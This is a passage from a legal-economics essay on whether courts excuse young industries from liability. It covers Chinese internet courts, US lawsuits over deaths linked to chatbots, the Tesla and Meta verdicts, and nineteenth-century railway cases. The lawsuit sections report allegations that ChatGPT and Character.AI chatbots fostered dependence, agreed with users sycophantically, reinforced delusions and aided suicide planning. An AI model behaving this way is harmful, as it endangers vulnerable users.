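*Relative Capture* (Wang 2018) uses a 2008 rule change to compare judges in a better way. That year the SPC sharply raised the minimum value of claims that intermediate courts would hear, so many disputes that would have gone to them went to district-level courts. Wang collected 4,275 lawsuits that listed companies had disclosed between 1998 and 2013. Private companies won about one more case in every four in the lower courts than in intermediate courts, and state-owned companies won about one fewer. Wang attributes the difference to tax revenue. District and county governments, which funded the lower courts, received most of the tax from private companies, while city governments received most of it from state-owned ones.

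This finding raises concerns about the internet courts, because they sit at the lower level and most big technology companies are private. But the data end before reforms that began in 2014 moved control of local courts' money and staff up to the provinces. According to the Beijing Internet Court's 2026 budget, the city now manages the finances of all its courts together. Districts therefore can't use funding to put pressure on the courts, though the city still benefits when its technology companies do well.

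Another comparison suggests that local bias was serious in some commercial cases. *Judicial Institution, Local Protection and Market Segmentation* studies the regional tribunals that the SPC opened from 2015, using 3,513 SPC commercial cases decided from 2013 to 2019. In disputes that plaintiffs pursued to an SPC rehearing, they won 30% at first instance, 26% on appeal and 72% at the rehearing. Some of that increase reflects selection, since the SPC reopens cases that show signs of a serious mistake. Even so, a victim who loses in a developer's home city has some reason to continue the case, if the victim's family can afford years of litigation.

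### Companies before and after the courts opened

Two teams have studied whether internet courts make companies more innovative. Both used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in places that got a new policy with the change in places that didn't. Suppose the average company in a city with an internet court goes from 10 patents a year to 16 after the court opens, while the average company elsewhere goes from 8 to 11. The first group gained six and the second gained three, so the court's estimated effect is the difference, three patents a year per company.

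Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Digital Justice Contribute to Firm Innovation?*, linked internet courts to significantly more innovation at Chinese listed companies, especially private companies and those facing a high risk of litigation. Jiang and Jiang (2026), in *Judicial Empowerment, Digital Governance, and Corporate Intelligent Technological Innovation*, studied non-financial listed companies from 2010 to 2022 and found more innovation in intelligent technology, partly because companies could raise money more easily. They found no sign that the courts helped a few "superstar" companies to dominate.

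The method assumes that companies in both groups would have followed the same trend if no court had opened. That is hard to believe here. The SPC put the courts in Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou because these cities were already centres of the internet industry, and companies there might well have pulled ahead during an AI boom anyway. Hangzhou also got a specialised intellectual property tribunal in September 2017, a few weeks after its internet court, so a rise in innovation there after that month could come from either.

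There are also only three courts, two of which opened in the same month. A study may include thousands of companies, but those in the same city share its government, universities and investors, so they aren't thousands of independent tests. One check is to pretend that the courts opened in three other cities, repeat this for many sets of cities, and see how often an equally large "effect" appears. Comparing the three actual court cities with other technology centres, such as Shanghai and Shenzhen, would be a stricter and more informative test.

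Even if the effect is real, it wouldn't show that the judges spared companies from liability. The Beijing court spent its early years mostly on copyright, so companies may have innovated more because they could quickly and cheaply stop others from copying their work. The stronger effect among companies at high risk of litigation fits this explanation, since they would benefit most from faster trials, but it would also fit leniency. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare companies that mostly sue with companies that mostly get sued.

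### Cheaper lawsuits

Li's *Online Courts and the Expansion of Litigation* begins with a standard economic model of when people go to court. Say a buyer has a claim for 5,000 yuan and thinks he has a 60% chance of winning, so he expects 3,000. The seller thinks the buyer's chance is 40% and expects to pay 2,000. If a trial costs each of them 1,500, the buyer will accept anything over 1,500 and the seller will pay up to 3,500, so they can settle. If an online trial costs each of them only 300, the buyer wants at least 2,700 and the seller will pay no more than 2,300, so they go to court. Lower costs also bring in people who would otherwise have given up their claims.

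Li tested this using the opening of the three courts and found that litigation rose substantially in their cities. The increase was especially large in procedural cases and cases where litigants had lawyers. The quality of the rulings did not fall significantly. Li's study covers the same three cities as the innovation studies, but its result is easier to believe because a court that makes suing easier should lead directly to more lawsuits.

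More lawsuits don't necessarily mean more money for injured people. Cheap procedure matters most for small claims. A family with a claim worth a million yuan would usually sue anyway, and its main problem would be proving what the developer did wrong.

### Lessons from an American patent court

The best-studied example of a specialised court changing the law is the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which Congress created in 1982 to hear almost all patent appeals. Before then, American courts upheld only about a third of the patents whose validity they decided. The legal scholars John Allison and Mark Lemley found that the share was 54% from 1989 to 1996. The economists Matthew Henry and John Turner found that rulings shifted in favour of patent owners after 1982, mainly because courts became less willing to declare patents invalid.

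These win rates may understate how much judges' attitudes changed, because owners of weaker patents had more reason to sue once courts became friendlier. The government was also becoming more favourable to patents in the 1980s, so it is hard to say how much of the change the court itself caused.

The Federal Circuit could shift patent law because its precedents bind every federal trial court in patent cases. A Chinese internet court's rulings don't bind even the district courts in its own city, so a similar shift would need the Supreme People's Court to adopt its reasoning. Specialised courts also don't always favour one side. Yang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Zhang, Li and Xu, which found that China's specialised intellectual property courts did not systematically favour stronger patent protection.

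### What injured people recover

None of these studies measures how much injured people recover. Yang and colleagues recorded damages for trade mark owners, the university report counted companies' wins in intellectual property cases, and Li counted lawsuits. The publicly known amounts come from cases the courts chose to publicise. In one, the Beijing Internet Court awarded 250,000 yuan in 2024 to a voice artist whose voice an AI company had copied.

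The recent change in jurisdiction could help fill this gap. In November 2025, claims over defective products bought online moved from the internet courts to district courts in the same three cities, much as disputes moved between court levels in Wang's study. Researchers could compare what injured buyers claimed and received before and after the move. If buyers recovered noticeably more from district judges for similar injuries, that would be the first direct evidence that the internet courts had favoured companies.

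Such a study would need records of judgments and settlements, but China Judgments Online has published far fewer rulings since 2021, and out-of-court settlements leave no public record. There may also be too few cases, since the Beijing court accepted only 173 product liability claims in its first year, and most of them probably did not involve serious injury.

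## What courts have done in cases of death and serious injury

The evidence on how judges treat bereaved families comes from a few individual cases, nearly all of them American, because counts of patents, trade mark awards and lawsuits don't measure it. Juries have found Tesla liable over its driver assistance, and Meta and YouTube liable over the design of their platforms. No court or jury appears to have decided yet whether a chatbot's developer must pay damages for a death.

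How much a case proves depends on its stage. A complaint contains only allegations. If the company asks the judge to dismiss the case, the judge assumes the family's allegations are true and decides whether the law would then allow the claim. A family that gets past this stage still has to prove its case.

| Case | Harm | Stage by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Ruling on the pleadings, May 2025; settled, January 2026 |
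| *Raine* and 11 other ChatGPT cases | Suicides, a killing, delusions | Coordinated before one judge, February 2026; no known ruling on the merits |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | Suicide of a man who had killed his mother | Allowed to proceed, April 2026; no known ruling on the merits |
| Eight states against OpenAI | Harm to children and adults | Complaints filed, October 2026 |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | One death, one serious injury | Verdict, August 2025; trial judge upheld it, February 2026 |
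| *K.G.M. v. Meta* | Worsened mental illness | Verdict, March 2026; on appeal |

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, says he became dependent on it within months, especially on a character from *Game of Thrones*, and withdrew from his family and his basketball team. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with that character. Garcia sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google.

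In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the companies' motions to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). The companies argued that they owed Setzer no duty of care. In Florida a defendant normally has to prevent someone's suicide only if it has custody of that person, as a hospital does, and Garcia conceded that nobody at Character.AI had custody of Setzer. Conway instead found a duty in a more general rule from a 1992 case about a power company. That rule requires anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others to take care to reduce it. Garcia alleged that the companies knew the app's dangers and could control them.

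This reasoning would support the claim of the patient with the blood clot, since a developer that releases a health chatbot creates a foreseeable risk in much the same way. Conway did not discuss whether a young industry should owe a lighter duty.

Conway relied partly on a Florida case to separate the chatbot app's defects from the ideas expressed in it. In that case, a man hit by a Lyft driver said the Lyft app had distracted the driver. Garcia complained about content as well as design flaws, which included missing age checks, chatbots that imitated human hesitation, and no way to screen out indecent material. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". A lawyer could say this about almost any harmful answer, so her test may let in more claims than it seems to.

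The companies also raised a free speech defence, comparing the chatbots to video game characters, which the First Amendment protects. Conway replied that they had not explained how the two were alike. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She based this doubt on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a language model selects what to remove from a website. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), published by AEI, a free-market think tank, called the ruling unfortunate. Conway left the question open, so a later court could accept the defence without contradicting her.

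The ruling on Google may matter most for collecting damages. Garcia alleged that Google contributed technology to the model, supplied the specialised computing it ran on, and in 2021 refused, on safety grounds, to release an earlier chatbot the founders had built at Google. Conway held that these facts, if true, could make Google liable as the maker of a defective component and for knowingly assisting Character Technologies. She dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia.

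These allegations never went to trial. On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court they had reached a "mediated settlement in principle", according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). The settlement covered suits in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finish the agreement or reopen the case. Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, lists the founders and Google among the defendants who settled.

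Character.AI declared bankruptcy nine months later. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, mentions both the lawsuits over minors' deaths and serious revenue problems, so the lawsuits alone shouldn't be blamed. In December the company announced that a buyer had bid over $32 million for its platform. Anyone with an unsettled injury claim against the company would have to share what remains with its other creditors, so a ruling that keeps a company as rich as Google in the case is very valuable to a family.

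### Raine and the coordinated ChatGPT cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT coached their son in planning his death, according to Fortune (2025).

OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer to the complaint. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been suicidal before he used it. It also said he had broken its terms, which require under-18s to have a parent's consent and forbid users to seek help in harming themselves, and it invoked Section 230. The claim that he was already suicidal is a serious defence because it bears on causation. The warnings could help OpenAI, but they could also hurt it, because they show that the system repeatedly detected danger and a jury may ask why the conversations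 then continued.

On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy grouped *Raine* with 11 other suits from four Californian counties, in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). At least six of the 12 suits concern deaths. The lawyers who asked for the grouping blame the same design features in each of their cases. They say ChatGPT stored intimate details, imitated human empathy, agreed with users too readily (which they call sycophancy) and kept them talking.

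OpenAI supported the grouping. Adam's father and the bank acting for the estate of a murdered woman opposed it. Until a coordinating judge took over, Murphy stayed all the cases and barred further argument over whether the complaints were legally sound. He did not rule on whether ChatGPT is a product or whether OpenAI was careless, and no such ruling seems to have followed by December.

Grouping the cases lets families share the cost of reviewing OpenAI's records, which the lawyers expect to run to terabytes. It also gives the coordinating judge unusual influence. If the judge decides that a chatbot's conversation is a service, the ruling will apply to a dozen families at once, though they could appeal.

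### The murder-suicide in Connecticut

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, in August 2025. Both estates sued OpenAI, alleging that over hundreds of hours of conversation ChatGPT confirmed Soelberg's belief that his family was spying on him and trying to kill him. His mother's estate sued in state court, in one of the 12 coordinated cases, and his own estate sued in federal court, in *Lyons v. OpenAI*.

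OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the son's case, arguing that the state case covered the same ground. Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI had repeatedly misstated the law on when a federal court must defer to a state court. The ruling concerned only which court would hear the claims.

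One of Seeborg's reasons could affect who wins later. A company's duty to warn depends on the risks it knew or should have known about. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that the risk of Soelberg's violence towards himself may not be the same as the risk towards Adams. A jury could therefore find that OpenAI should have warned about one risk but not the other.

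The mother's estate will probably have more difficulty showing that OpenAI owed her a duty, because she was not the user. It can reply that she was not a random stranger, because the estates allege that her son had been telling the chatbot about her for months. In the suit over the shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has a stronger argument that it could not have foreseen the harm. The company has also said that ChatGPT gave the gunman only factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage a crime, according to Faegre Drinker, a law firm. Florida's prosecutors are investigating that shooting and a separate killing at the University of South Florida.

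A judge can also act before anyone is hurt. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco court that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that she was in immediate danger. Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order placed little burden on the company.

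### The states sue

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states shared lawyers and that large parts of their complaints were identical. The suits rely on consumer protection law and accuse OpenAI of hurting children and deceiving adults, according to the Associated Press's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying it’s hurting kids* (2026).

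The eight states suing OpenAI say that it built ChatGPT to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes the company's reply that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. OpenAI also said it would rather work with states on industry-wide rules. Florida had sued in June, and British Columbia, Canada, in September.

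Under consumer protection law, a state usually has to show that a company misled the public or treated it unfairly, but doesn't have to prove that the product caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of a family's case. The remedies are mostly penalties and orders to change the product, so a win might do little for the family. The same approach had just worked against Meta, which agreed in August to pay $942 million and, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram*, to change how it treats young users.

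The plaintiffs' group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits by families against OpenAI in the same week, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The claims in all three were still allegations.

### The verdict against Tesla

Driver assistance has a longer record in court. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached for it while pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of his speed. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

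Her family and Angulo settled with McGee and took Tesla to trial in federal court in Miami. They argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and encouraged them to trust it too much. Tesla answered that McGee had admitted fault and that no car then on sale could have prevented the crash. Tesla had said it couldn't find some of the crash data, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer.

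On 1 August 2025 the jury found the car's design defective and Tesla's warnings inadequate. It set compensation at about $129 million, holding Tesla responsible for 33% (about $43 million) and the driver for the rest. It added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Florida extended strict product liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976, so it didn't matter that neither victim had bought or used the car.

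Straight after the verdict, Tesla said the jury's decision would set back road safety and endanger the industry's efforts to develop life-saving technology. It asked Judge Beth Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and she refused in February 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal, so the award may not be final.

Tesla has fared better in other courts. Two Californian juries cleared it in 2023, one of them in a case over a driver's death. Jeremy Banner died when his Tesla drove under a lorry's trailer with Autopilot on. In February 2025 a Florida state appeals court refused to let his widow seek punitive damages, partly because Tesla had followed industry and regulatory standards, though she could still seek compensation. The Hangzhou court also relied on industry custom in Liang's case over the wrong campus, but the Florida judges used it only to decide whether Tesla deserved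 punishment.

When a vehicle with automated functions kills someone, the person at the wheel has often been the first to be held responsible. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Uber settled with members of her family within weeks. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

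In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the first social media addiction case to reach a verdict. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman the court called K.G.M., said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this had worsened her mental illness. K.G.M.'s lawyers focused on features such as autoplay to avoid Section 230 (Huamani, 2026, *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform*).

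The jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in their design and their warnings. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta owed 70% of each, $4.2 million in total, and Google owed the remaining $1.8 million. According to Daily Journal, the jurors voted 10 to 2 on negligence and 9 to 3 on damages. A California civil verdict needs at least nine votes, so another jury could easily have gone the other way.

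The legal test helps explain how she won on causation, where many claims fail. Jurors had to decide whether the companies' conduct was a "substantial factor" in her harm, which it could be even though she had other troubles. On warnings, they had to consider what a reasonable platform operator would have done, not merely what other platforms did.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied Meta and Google a new trial on 9 June. She rejected their argument that Section 230 shielded them (Insurance Journal, 2026) and, according to a statement from K.G.M.'s lawyers, refused to throw out the jury's decision (Social Media Victims Law Center, *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict*, 2026). Both companies appealed in July. Meta's spokesperson told MediaPost that the claim was an improper way around Section 230 and the First Amendment (*Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn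 'Addiction' Verdict*). An appeals court that agreed could weaken claims against AI developers too, because families suing over chatbots have also built their cases on design to avoid these legal protections.

Only one case from the Los Angeles group has produced a verdict. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reports that Meta settled the next one in October, during jury selection. Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled on 2 November, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*.

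### China, the European Union and the United Kingdom

No published Chinese, EU or British judgment appears to have decided whether a company is liable for a death caused by a chatbot or by driver assistance. Many judgments go unreported, so a few such rulings may exist.

In China, Gao Yaning died in January 2016 when his car hit a road sweeper in Hebei, and his family sued Tesla in Beijing. Tesla accepted two years after the crash that Autopilot had been on, but no judgment on its responsibility seems to be public. In March 2025, three students died in Anhui when a Xiaomi car hit a barrier shortly after its driver assistance had returned control to the driver. Within weeks, the industry ministry told carmakers to stop advertising such systems as autonomous driving.

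The best-known Chinese case about companion chatbots is criminal. In September 2025 a Shanghai court imprisoned two developers of an app called Alien Chat for producing obscene material for profit, because users had sexual conversations with its characters. The developers appealed. The case involved no death, but the court was willing to treat what a chatbot writes as its developers' own work, whereas the Hangzhou court did not see the chatbot's promise to Liang that way. In December 2025 the internet regulator published draft rules that would require a human to take over when a user of a companion chatbot talks about suicide.

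European regulators have also acted sooner than the courts. Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika in February 2023, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people, and later fined its maker €5 million. A Belgian man died by suicide in 2023 after weeks of talking to a chatbot. His widow spoke to a newspaper, but no court judgment is known. Seven French families, two of whose daughters had died, sued TikTok in November 2024 over content about suicide and self-harm.

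The closest British decision is a coroner's 2022 finding that online content contributed to the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen large amounts of self-harm material on Instagram and Pinterest. A coroner cannot decide who is liable, so the finding brought her family no damages.

Several ordinary causes could explain this silence:

- American lawyers commonly take injury cases for a share of the winnings. In much of Europe the loser pays both sides' costs, which is frightening for a family facing a large company.
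- American juries can award punitive damages on a scale that European and Chinese courts do not, and plaintiffs can demand far more of a company's records.
- The claims that the EU's new Product Liability Directive makes easier have not started.
- Chinese courts publish fewer judgments than they used to, and European trial courts publish only some of theirs.

Some foreign families also sue in America, where most of the companies are based. The parents of four British children sued TikTok in Delaware in 2025. A Canadian mother sued OpenAI in California in June 2026 over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. Law360 describes Bowen Wan, whose parents sued there over her death from epilepsy, as a Chinese national. So a Chinese or British court may never rule on a serious injury to a Chinese or British user.

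### Did any court excuse a grave harm to protect an industry?

No court in these cases gave industry growth as its reason for denying compensation to a seriously injured person. In both Conway and Bloom, the court ruled largely against companies that had warned of damage to their industry.

Injured people did lose some claims because of statutes. Section 230 blocked the Rohingya refugees' claim against Facebook. Families of patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it relied on a faulty algorithm to cut off elderly people's care and that some of them died. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but let the breach of contract claims continue. The closest judges came to sparing a new technology on their own initiative was the ruling on Banner's death, which affected only punitive damages.

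This evidence is weaker than it looks because Conway, Murphy and Seeborg were deciding early procedural questions, which give judges little chance to weigh an industry's interests. Courts can do so later, when they set the standard of care or review a large award. The appeal in *K.G.M.* may well be the first important test.

These cases also do not show whether an early ruling for a developer weakens later claims over deaths. The Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in the radio host's case only two days before Conway ruled in *Garcia*, too late for the companies there to build an argument on it. The first good test could come in the coordinated Californian cases, where OpenAI's lawyers can cite both rulings.

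### Why filed and settled cases are a skewed sample

A small group of lawyers has shaped this record. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project brought *Garcia*, later represented five other families against Character.AI, and brought most of the suits in the Californian group. Firms that are paid only if they win have an incentive to choose cases with young victims, clear facts and defendants who can pay. They also need evidence, so a case is far more likely to reach court if the user left a long written conversation than if they asked a voice assistant one question. People who don't realise that an AI system contributed to their injury, such as patients whose hospital used one to read a scan, may never sue.

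Companies then choose which of these cases a court will decide. Suppose a company faces 2,000 similar claims and expects that losing the first trial would raise the average cost of settling the others by $10,000. A loss would cost it $20 million on top of the first award. If it thinks it has an even chance of losing, avoiding the trial is worth $10 million, far more than the $3 million in compensation that K.G.M. won.

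Social media companies and Tesla have settled some of the cases against them. Thousands of social media cases are pending in Los Angeles, and TikTok and Snap settled before the first trial there. Claims Journal's *Google's YouTube Settles Case Over Social Media Harm to Children* (2026) reports that YouTube settled another case in June. The first trial in the parallel federal litigation was called off days before it was due to start, according to the law firm Hollingsworth LLP. Tesla reportedly refused to settle the Key Largo case for $60 million. Within weeks of a $243 million verdict against it in that case, it settled two Californian suits over fatal crashes.

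Because lawyers choose which cases to bring, filed cases are stronger than the average victim's. The success of early claims such as *Garcia* may therefore be a poor guide to what an ordinary victim could win. Settlement has the opposite effect because it removes some of the strongest cases before judgment. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a family that settled received full compensation or took a small sum because it could not afford to wait.

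## What liability relief did for earlier industries

Rulings on AI are too recent to show whether protection for a young industry fades as the industry grows, but railways, steam boilers and cars have a longer record. From the 1840s, American judges limited what such industries had to pay for accidents, and some judges explained why, so we can count the years until legislators or later judges undid the rules.

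### A railway worker's hand

On 30 October 1837 Nicholas Farwell was driving a passenger train when it ran off the rails at Newton, near Boston, and a wheel crushed his right hand. A switchman named Whitcomb had allegedly left the track set the wrong way. Friedman's *Work Accidents* begins the history of workplace injury law with this case.

An employer is liable to strangers for what its employees carelessly do at work, so a passenger hurt by a railway worker's carelessness could sue the railway. In *Nicholas Farwell vs. The Boston and Worcester Rail Road Corporation* (1842), Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw held that another employee could not. He reasoned that Farwell had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, including the carelessness of other workers, and that his wage of two dollars a day, more than he had earned as a machinist, paid him for those risks. Shaw also thought employees would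 be safer if they watched one another, reported careless colleagues and left if the company did nothing.

The wage argument has some force. If drivers faced a 1 in 200 chance each year of an injury that cost them $6,000, an extra $30 a year would cover their average loss, or 10 cents a day over 300 working days. But the extra pay gives a railway a reason to hire careful switchmen only if drivers know which railways are dangerous and demand more money to work for them.

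Farwell's lawyers pointed out that a driver has no control over a switchman far down the line. Shaw replied that nobody could say how far apart two employees had to be before the rule stopped applying, and that the employer's exemption from liability didn't depend only on employees being able to watch each other. Reasoning that fits the result this loosely may reflect an unstated wish to help an industry, but the ruling is weak evidence of Shaw's motives. Although he wrote that judges may consider "policy and general convenience", he never mentioned the growth of the railways, and he illustrated his rule with a blacksmith's shop and a ropewalk.

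*Farwell*'s effect on later cases is much clearer. By 1851 the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court could list three English cases and two from New York that had followed the same rule. In 1879, in *Walker v. Boston & Maine Railroad*, it decided two suits over employees who had died because a colleague misplaced a switch. The court disposed of both with one sentence about the cause of the accidents and citations to *Farwell* and one later case.

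So a rule from a case about a crushed hand settled claims about deaths 37 years later, without any discussion of whether deaths should be treated differently. The rule applied because the victim was an employee, however bad the injury. By then the railways were no longer a young industry, as US track had grown from under 3,000 miles in 1840 to about 93,000 in 1880. A court's classification of a chatbot as a service could last in the same way, although the Hangzhou court that classified one this way in Liang's case can't bind other judges as Shaw's court could.

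### Fire and boilers in New York

In July 1854 a New York Central engine set fire to the railway's own woodshed in Syracuse. The fire spread to a house 130 feet away, owned by Ryan, and destroyed it along with several others. In *Ryan v. New York Central R.R. Co.* (1866), Judge Hunt assumed that the railway had been careless but still ruled in its favour. He reasoned that a fire's spread depends on the wind, the weather and what the neighbouring buildings are made of, so the loss of Ryan's house was too remote a result of the carelessness for the railway to be liable.

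He added that making a careless owner pay for every house a fire reached would be "the destruction of all civilized society", because no amount of care could prevent all such fires and no private fortune could pay for them. He thought people in "a commercial country" should insure their own houses.

Hunt was protecting householders as well as railways. He wrote about servants, children and crowded cities, and cited the Harper publishing firm as a careless owner whom nobody had sued. But his rule gave the most relief where the damage was greatest. New York law already made a railway pay if its sparks landed directly on someone's house. If the fire then spread to nine more houses, the railway would pay for only one of the ten, however careless it had been. Companies that can't pay for a disaster have too little reason to prevent it, yet Hunt treated their inability to pay as a reason to excuse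 them. If an AI agent caused a failure in one company's systems that then spread to thousands of others, its developer could make a similar argument.

New York judges were more open about the needs of industry in *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873). The Saratoga Paper Company's steam boiler had exploded and landed on Harvey Losee's property, and he argued that whoever ran it should pay whether or not they had been careless. Robert Earl, one of the commissioners whom New York had appointed to clear its top court's backlog, rejected the argument. "We must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads," he wrote. He reasoned that Losee was compensated by sharing in "the general good" and by having the right to put a boiler on his own land.

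Earl's reasoning is explicitly about innovation, or close to it, though he was defending industry as a whole rather than a new invention. His rule decided less than his tone suggests, because a jury had already found the paper company careless and the rule mattered only for the claims against two other defendants.

The companion case, *Losee v. Clute*, was harsher. Losee sued the boiler's makers, who were also shareholders in the paper company. Witnesses testified that the makers had used poor iron and knew the boiler would stand near houses and shops. The New York Court of Appeals still ruled against him because it thought the risk of injury to him was too remote from the makers, whose customer had accepted and tested the boiler.

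### England's contrary ruling

Five years before *Losee*, English judges had reached the opposite result in a dispute between two industries. Mill owners in Lancashire built a reservoir over forgotten mine shafts, and the water burst through and flooded Fletcher's coal mine. The owners had not been careless, though their engineer and contractor had. In the House of Lords' decision, *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), Lord Cranworth said that a person who collects something dangerous on his land must pay if it escapes and does damage, "however careful he may have been". Lord Cairns limited the rule to uses of land he called "non-natural".

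Earl considered the English ruling in *Rylands* and refused to follow it, because American courts required proof of carelessness when a dam broke or a fire spread. The two countries therefore had opposite rules for some of the same accidents while both were industrialising quickly. Comparing their growth would not show the effect of the liability rule, since they also differed in land, immigration, tariffs and much else. *Rylands* shows that a court in a leading industrial country could impose strict liability without discussing what it would cost industry.

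The English rule also weakened over time. In 1946 the House of Lords refused to apply it to an inspector injured by an exploding shell inside a munitions factory, because nothing had escaped from the site. In 2003 the House confirmed that the rule doesn't cover personal injury.

### Did judges subsidise industry?

Morton Horwitz, a legal historian at Harvard, based a general theory on such rulings in *The Transformation of American Law, 1780–1860* (1977). He argued that American law had once made people pay for the harm they caused even when they had not been careless, and that judges replaced this rule with a weak form of fault liability to help industry grow. The change left part of the cost of accidents with the victims, which in effect subsidized mills and railways without any legislature having to vote for it or raise a tax.

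Horwitz worked mainly from published opinions and treatises, and his book stops in 1860, before *Ryan* and *Losee*. Gary Schwartz, a law professor in Los Angeles, thought historians had paid too much attention to New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, so he studied other states. *The Torts History Scholarship of Gary Schwartz* (Rabin, 2002) reports that for a 1981 article he read every accident and injury opinion that the supreme courts of New Hampshire and California issued in the nineteenth century. For a 1989 article he read the opinions of the highest courts of South Carolina, Maryland and Delaware up to 1860.

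He found little sign of an earlier age of strict liability. After industry arrived, the judges whose opinions he read applied fault liability firmly and were reluctant to dismiss a claim because the victim had also been careless. They held railways and other carriers to a standard between fault and strict liability. The main exceptions to this firm approach were claims by injured workers and by people harmed by the government.

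Other evidence supports Schwartz. Open Casebook cites the historian Peter Karsten, who found that nineteenth-century plaintiffs faced no new obstacles in negligence cases. Even New York's judges sometimes treated new technology as a reason to require more of a company. The Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Corwin v. New York & Erie Railroad Co., 1855* describes how the state's highest court found the old rules about straying animals inadequate for railroads and enforced a statutory duty to fence the line. *Brown v. Kendall*, the 1850 Massachusetts case that historians often cite for the arrival of fault liability, concerned a man who hit another with a stick while separating two fighting dogs, not an industrial accident.

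But Schwartz's sample has problems. Rabin points out that California industrialised late, and that supreme court opinions are an incomplete guide to how the law worked. These opinions leave out everyone who settled, lost at trial or never sued, as published AI cases do. Rabin's main criticism is that fault liability looks stronger than it was if one ignores the many rules under which a careless defendant owed nothing. *Farwell*, *Ryan* and *Losee v. Clute* all created or applied such rules.

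Schwartz seems right that most judges didn't abandon strict liability to help industry. Horwitz's theory better explains how courts treated workers, who made up a large part of the victims. In the year to June 1890, American railways killed about 2,450 of their own employees and fewer than 300 passengers. A court could therefore treat passengers generously and still spare a railway from paying for most of the deaths among its employees and passengers.

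### How long each protection lasted

Workers got relief first from legislators, although, according to an essay from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, employers' defences had begun to weaken in the courts by the late nineteenth century. In 1887 Massachusetts made employers liable for the carelessness of anyone in charge of a railway switch, almost exactly the kind of carelessness that had injured Farwell. Congress abolished the fellow-employee defence for interstate railways in 1908.

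Workers' compensation replaced the old rules for most other jobs from 1911 onwards. The employer paid whether or not anyone had been careless, and the worker gave up the right to sue for full damages. New York's highest court struck down the state's first compulsory law on 24 March 1911. The next day, a fire at the Triangle shirtwaist factory in Manhattan killed 146 people. Voters amended the state constitution in 1913 to allow a new one.

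The effect on safety depended on the industry. The economist James Chelius found that deaths involving machinery fell after states adopted workers' compensation, while Price Fishback found that deaths in coal mines rose. Miners worked in scattered rooms where managers could not easily supervise them, so guaranteed compensation may have reduced the miners' caution more than it increased their employers'.

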